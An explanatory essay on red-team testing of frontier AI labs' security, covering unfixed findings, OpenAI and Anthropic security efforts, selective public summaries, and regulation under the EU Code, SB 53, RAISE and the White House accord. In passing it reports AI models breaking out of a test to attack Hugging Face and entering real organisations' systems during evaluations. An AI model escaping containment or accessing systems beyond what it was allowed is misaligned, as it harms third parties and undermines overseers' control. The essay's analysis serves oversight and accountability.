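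In 2020, the US Defense Department's internal auditor, its Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), followed up on what military organisations had done about flaws found by the department's red teams. Four of that audit's recommendations were still open in June 2026. One was for the head of US Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, to rank the unfixed flaws in red-team reports by risk and deal with the most dangerous immediately. Any that the command couldn't fix immediately were to go on an approved plan with milestones.

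This request is modest because it lets the command leave many flaws open as long as it writes down what it will do about them. The recommendation was still open after six years. That doesn't prove the flaws remain, since the command may have fixed them without yet satisfying the auditors.

The wider backlog was growing when the audit appeared. According to DoD OIG's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity*, the department had 330 open cybersecurity recommendations at the end of September 2019. By August 2020, DoD OIG counted 459, an increase of 39 percent in eleven months. These totals cover every kind of cybersecurity audit, and they may have risen because auditors recommended more, because the department fixed less, or both. But some of the open recommendations dated from 2011, which shows that a large organisation with its own inspectors can leave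 known problems open for nine years.

After a CBEST test, a British bank and its supervisors agree on a repair plan. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) makes these plans the main focus for dealing with weaknesses in the firms tested. Even so, the latest findings are rather basic. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms, in which testers exploited unpatched machines, weak passwords, accounts with too many rights, and networks with too few internal barriers. They found passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, much as CISA's team had at the federal agency. Some firms' help desks barely checked who was calling.

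The testers also got past the firms' monitoring, some of which was poorly tuned or couldn't detect data leaving the network. The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics in all, an average of about 36 per test. It warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place, and blames recurring flaws on problems such as poor records of equipment, weak control of accounts and inadequate oversight of suppliers.

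This doesn't show that any particular bank ignored its last report, because the Bank of England publishes combined results, which don't separate a firm's repeated mistakes from those already found at other firms. Testers also look for weaknesses they can exploit, and even a well-run bank will have a few. But these firms know that regulators may test them and have strong reasons to prepare, so an AI lab with less experience of such tests shouldn't expect to do better.

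The Bank of England advises firms to plan repairs around how much risk each step removes, and to check that fixes are installed and work in practice. It also strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments. A lab might ask the original red team to retry its old route and a different team to look for a new one. The original team knows exactly where the weakness was, but it may share the lab's assumptions about what the repair has to stop.

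### Speed against security at OpenAI

Many lasting fixes slow down research, which gives AI labs another reason to leave findings unaddressed. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that protection against states would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. Gupta notes that such steps could slow model development.

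Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Three people said the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or closed-off environments, where researchers test models. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security".

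OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to a *New York Times* story that also appears in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards. OpenAI's models later broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

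The employees were worried about what the models might do, not about someone stealing them, and neither they nor Reuters' sources were reporting red-team results. Most of the sources are anonymous, and the *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright. Still, the *Times* saw the messages themselves, which are fairly direct evidence that a release date took priority over at least one security warning.

Outside researchers had mixed experiences reporting flaws to OpenAI. When Hacktron told the company in July how it had broken in, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. The foundation's Patrick Wardle told the *Times*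 that the report stalled in the bug bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. A spokesperson told the *Times* that the company takes every report seriously and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised.

Wardle's report reached OpenAI easily but got to the right engineers only through personal contacts. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* (2026) recommends that other companies measure where findings stall before they reach someone who can fix them. If OpenAI published those measurements for its own bounty, outsiders could judge whether Wardle's experience was unusual.

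### Moving engineers into security work

Both companies moved large numbers of engineers into security in 2026. Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort in early April, when it concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

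Exit criteria are a good way to keep a temporary effort from ending before the repairs are finished, but Anthropic hasn't published its criteria. Anthropic says the effort overlooked model evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and its models got into real organisations' systems during these evaluations. Cathedral's break-in in October showed that suppliers' software was another gap. Cathedral's earlier failure against Anthropic's own software is at least consistent with the repairs there having worked.

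OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure in August, according to one of Reuters' sources. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* gives the same share but calls them product engineers. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reproduces a 3 November post in which the company announced further security work. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to test the company's defences alongside OpenAI staff. OpenAI is also more than quadrupling its bounty for critical flaws and will pay up to $172,000 for exceptional ones.

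Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, said his firm would also help assess the fixes, according to The Tribune. An outside check on repairs is welcome, but Cathedral is also supposed to help develop the defences, so it may be judging its own advice. Because its researchers will work openly with OpenAI's teams, the exercise will also be a poor test of whether the defenders would notice a spy.

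Temporarily moving product engineers to security work suits repairs that have an end, such as retiring an old system. It suits detection less well, because a lab still needs someone to read the alerts after those engineers return to product work.

### Whether a failed exercise delays anything

A lab would have the strongest reason to fix the problems red-teamers find if it couldn't train or release its next model until it did. Both companies have shown that they can stop work for security. In August OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. Many tasks involving Astra, its most capable model at the time, stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it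 estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work it covers.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and let repaired ones back into use only after a new certification. After the July incidents, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. DT Next reports that in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns.

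These delays followed real incidents, flaws in training or worrying behaviour by models, and none followed a red team's success in reaching the weights. Neither company's account of its pauses includes a rule that failing an attack exercise would delay training or release. The closest is OpenAI's requirement that Astra's tasks wait for a secure environment, which makes work depend on a security standard but not on the result of an outside attack exercise.

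A pause is expensive compared with the repairs in the invented plan. If all 400 researchers stopped work for two weeks, the lab would lose 800 researcher-weeks. The four lasting fixes cost 33 hours a week, or about 43 researcher-weeks a year. They would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of such a stoppage by a little over 5 percentage points, even before counting the harm from a stolen model. (The isolation that SL5 calls for would cost far more, so this sum doesn't justify every fix.)

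A rule that blocked a model's release whenever the red team succeeded could backfire, because managers would have a reason to narrow the test's scope, refuse to help the team or hire a weaker one. The lab could instead delay the release only if repairs were overdue. If the red team reached the weights, the release could still go ahead on time, provided that the lab closed the path by the agreed deadline and the team failed when it tried again. Managers would still be tempted to set late deadlines, so someone who isn't responsible for the release would have to approve them.

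## Who sees the results and what they can rely on

Whoever approves those repair deadlines has to read the red team's report, but few people outside a lab ever see one. The unconfirmed rating that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 leaked when two unnamed people described it to the *Financial Times* for a report of 4 December 2026.

Gupta describes the assessments as "security reviews" and the Reuters story in Daily Sabah calls them "security assessments", but neither account identifies the assessors or explains what they did. A red team may have tried to steal the weights, or a consultant may have compared the labs' paperwork with RAND's benchmarks. If a red team succeeded on a criminal's budget, the labs would know of a route that works, whereas the weights might still be hard to steal if a consultant found a missing policy. "Just below SL3" is also vague, because a lab could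 lack one minor measure or an entire layer of defence.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the newspaper on the record that neither company was fully at SL3. She may have relied on the same assessments, so she isn't necessarily an independent source.

Her view matched what others had already published. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, had put the leading labs at roughly SL3. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic admitted that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. According to Gupta, Anthropic added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. Such an admission is easier to believe than a claim of success, since a company has little reason to understate its security. The leak added a rating of both labs on one scale.

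### What a lab's own summary can leave out

A full red-team report becomes less useful to an attacker once the lab fixes the flaws it lists, but it still describes how the systems fit together, which defences the team couldn't get past and how quickly the defenders react. The lab therefore has a good reason to publish only a summary, which outsiders can't check against the full report.

A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. After the invented exercise, the lab could truthfully announce that an outside red team had attacked it for twelve weeks and failed to reach its main store of model weights. Readers would not learn that the team had got into a complete copy of the store, on a forgotten server, a week before it tried the original.

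A lab could also run several exercises and publish only the best result. Suppose an outside team has a 70 percent chance of reaching the weights each time. In four independent exercises, the chance that at least one attack fails is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76 percent. The lab could then truthfully publish one failed attack, and readers wouldn't know that the team usually succeeds.

Even a lab that did well has a security reason to withhold its result, so readers can't simply treat silence as a bad sign. If publication did no harm, labs with good results would publish them, and readers could assume the worst about the others.

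Even an honest lab can report only what it knows. According to iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian account of Anthropic's August report, the company's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not work for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there. An internal setting had switched off the filters and the logs. In February 2026, while the fault was still present, Anthropic published a risk report that did not consider those platforms a source of risk. It discovered the fault in April.

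Readers who trusted the company in February would have been misinformed even if the company was being honest. That failure concerned misuse of a model, but a lab could just as easily overlook an unlogged copy of its weights.

### Having an outsider vouch for the result

One compromise is the attestation that a supervisor signs at the end of a TIBER-EU test. The supervisor's test manager has taken part in the important decisions, so the attestation gives some assurance that the bank didn't rig the scope or warn its defenders. But it certifies only the procedure, so a bank can receive one even if the red team reached every flag. An attestation for an AI lab would be more useful if it also gave the outcome. A lab that adopts the procedure voluntarily can't sign its own attestation, so it needs a public body willing to supervise the test from the start.

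A lab could instead give the full results to a government body in confidence. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, includes a version of this. Before putting a model on the market, a lab that follows the code sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that covers security as well as the model's behaviour. Officials can then ask questions that the public can't. But the public has to trust the officials' conclusions, because the officials can't fully explain them.

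The Bank of England publishes the combined findings of many CBEST tests. This works less well for AI labs because there are so few of them. If a regulator published combined findings from three labs, a knowledgeable reader could probably guess which lab had which problem.

The lab could also publish a short statement of scope, duration and outcome, and have someone who has read the full report confirm that the statement is fair. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done something similar on another subject. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from AI systems that automate AI research. METR criticised the argument for missing the possibility that research might speed up substantially before AI fully automated it, but separately reported no issues with how Anthropic had presented the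 available evidence.

A red-team report would benefit from separate judgments of the lab's security and of the public summary. A reviewer could then disagree with the lab about how secure it is and still confirm that the summary left out nothing that would change a reader's mind.

Anthropic also gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal documents and had it assess the honesty of the August report. According to iXBT, the review was mostly favourable, but it described one section as more reassuring than the full record justified and noted that the most informative incident was missing from the public version. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it.

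A lab's own model is hardly an independent reviewer. Still, readers of the model's review know that Anthropic left out something important, but not what it was. Without such a note, readers can't tell whether anything important is missing. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report moderately encouraging "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

The reviewer could be an evaluator who already works inside the lab. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reports. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator could read a red-team report without it leaving the building. The lab would have to extend the evaluator's job from models to security, and protect one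 more person from recruitment by spies.

### What an outsider needs to judge a "pass"

A "pass" means little unless the lab states its criterion for passing. A lab that counted only whether the red team reached the weights could announce a pass even if one of its two layers of defence had failed, a result RAND would count as a failure.

The table lists what a reader would need, with an example of what the lab in the invented exercise could publish. In the example, the team has six people.

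| What an outsider needs to know | What the invented lab could publish |
|---|---|
| The goal and the attacker | Reach the weights of the newest model, as a foreign intelligence service would; research secrets were not a goal |
| The testers | The firm's name, its experience with state attackers, and any other business it does with the lab |
| The effort | Six testers for twelve weeks, without the defenders' knowledge |
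| What was out of bounds | The cloud company's own systems, bribery, and moving the weights out of the network |
| Help from the lab | A researcher's account and laptop, in the eighth week |
| The result | Without help, the team reached an internal document system; with help, it reached a complete copy of the weights store; it did not reach the main store |
| What the defenders noticed | One alert in the fifth week, which nobody followed up, and deliberate noise in the last week |
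| Repairs | Four findings, with the date and result of each retest |
| Other exercises | The number in the past three years, and how each ended |

A thief could not learn from any of this which server to attack or how. The entry on exclusions is the most sensitive, because a spy who learns that nobody tested the cloud company may decide to attack it first. The lab could give the full entry only to a supervisor and tell the public that it had excluded one major supplier.

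Readers also need definitions. For example, Anthropic's admission concerns "sophisticated insiders". Someone relying on the company's protection against ordinary insiders would want to know whether an administrator at a cloud company that holds the weights counts as ordinary or sophisticated.

The public version of the report might be enough for a customer who only wants to know whether the lab is likely to lose their data. A government deciding whether a lab can safely train a model that would be dangerous if stolen should see the full report, because it has to judge whether the test's exclusions matter.

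### Who chooses the testers, and who writes the standard

A detailed statement is less reassuring if the lab picked a weak team. The lab normally chooses the testers, sets the scope and pays for the work. Dividing these jobs among different parties would help more than asking the testers to be honest. For instance, labs could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the team and approve the scope. The lab would still need the power to forbid an attack that might damage a training run, but the testers could record each refusal in their report.

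A lab could also give its testing firm a contractual right to correct it in public. If the lab said it had passed the test and the firm's report didn't support that, the firm could say the claim was misleading without revealing why. A firm that hoped for another contract might never use this right, so the right would work better alongside a rule that the lab must change firms regularly.

Hiring an independent team doesn't make the security standard independent of the firms that sell tests. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, which calls for the kind of test Irregular sells and so could increase demand for its services. The European Commission's Code now cites the report as an example of guidance that labs can use to describe their security.

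This is a reason to be cautious about RAND's recommendation, but a fairly weak reason to reject it. Most of RAND's benchmarks concern defences that Irregular has no obvious stake in. It would also be hard to write a good specification for red-teaming without help from the people who do it. They can advise on what a demanding test involves, while someone who doesn't sell tests decides whether labs must be tested and which firms qualify to test them.

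Labs have the opposite interest, since they would have to pay for the tests and deal with the results. They are also helping to write the rules. Under the White House accord of September 2026, the signatory companies will meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their ...". Labs and testing firms might not keep each other in check, because both could be content with a test that is frequent, profitable for the firm and easy for the lab to pass.

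### What the rules require

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the *Financial Times* that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Existing rules mostly require labs to have protections and describe them. An auditor can check a description by reading policies and records, but that won't show whether the protections would stop an attacker.

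#### The EU Code of Practice

The Code comes closest to requiring a test attack. Labs that sign it commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure". They must also set a Security Goal that "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

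That list doesn't name states. The lab has to consider its models' current and expected capabilities, so it would struggle to justify ignoring states if its models were dangerous enough. But a lab that expected its attackers to be criminals and insiders could set a goal close to SL3 and never test itself against anyone stronger.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists regular independent external reviews, frequent red-teaming and bug bounties among the Code's measures for checking security. Since the reviews and the red-teaming are separate items, a lab might be able to cover both with an outside review of its documents and red-teaming by its own staff. It can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its Model Report.

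The Model Report must include "any available reports" from "security reviews undertaken by an independent external party", but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A lab could therefore keep a report from the AI Office by signing a confidentiality agreement with its testers. The Code requires the lab to describe the access and resources it gave people who test its models, but not those it gave people who test its security. If the Commission added that requirement, officials could tell a twelve-week attack from a short review of paperwork.

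A lab doesn't have to follow the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026, including by requesting information, so it could presumably ask for a red-team report that the lab hadn't volunteered.

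The security commitment also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must address the use of "third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to assess how well the lab's measures reduce them. It must also address cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law doesn't require third parties to test the cybersecurity.

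Large developers must describe these practices and update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen writes that they must also disclose whether third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and these grounds would cover nearly everything of interest in a red-team report.

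A federal law based on the disclosure rules that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June might not go much further. The rules would require developers to test their models for four categories of risk, publish a summary of the results, and issue a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic acknowledged that transparency alone isn't sufficient for advanced AI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) described the bill, before the state finalised it, as requiring "reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections, and safeguards". By that description, a lab would have to maintain reasonable security as well as describe it, but would have no explicit duty to let outside red teams test it.

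A duty to be reasonably secure might encourage testing, because after a theft a lab could use a series of red-team exercises to show that it had taken care. But a report could also count against the lab if the thief used a flaw that the testers had found and the lab had left open. The lab's lawyers may therefore prefer a vague report, or none. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting labs that test themselves and fix the flaws on time.

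#### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and one page long (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor can't establish that by reading policies alone, so the wording suggests more than a paperwork check.

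But these controls apply to the models themselves. The companies agreed to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The signatories did not mention theft of the weights. An auditor could do everything the accord calls for without examining the lab's defences against a foreign intelligence service.

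The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must also ensure that the company fixes any problems. Board members can fund expensive repairs more easily than the security team can, so this arrangement could be useful if the company extended the audit to its own security. The companies did not commit to publishing the report or showing it to the government. The accord also doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two labs could both report a clean audit after very different amounts of scrutiny.

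The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If Congress codified only those steps, a lab would still have no duty to let an outside team try to steal its weights.
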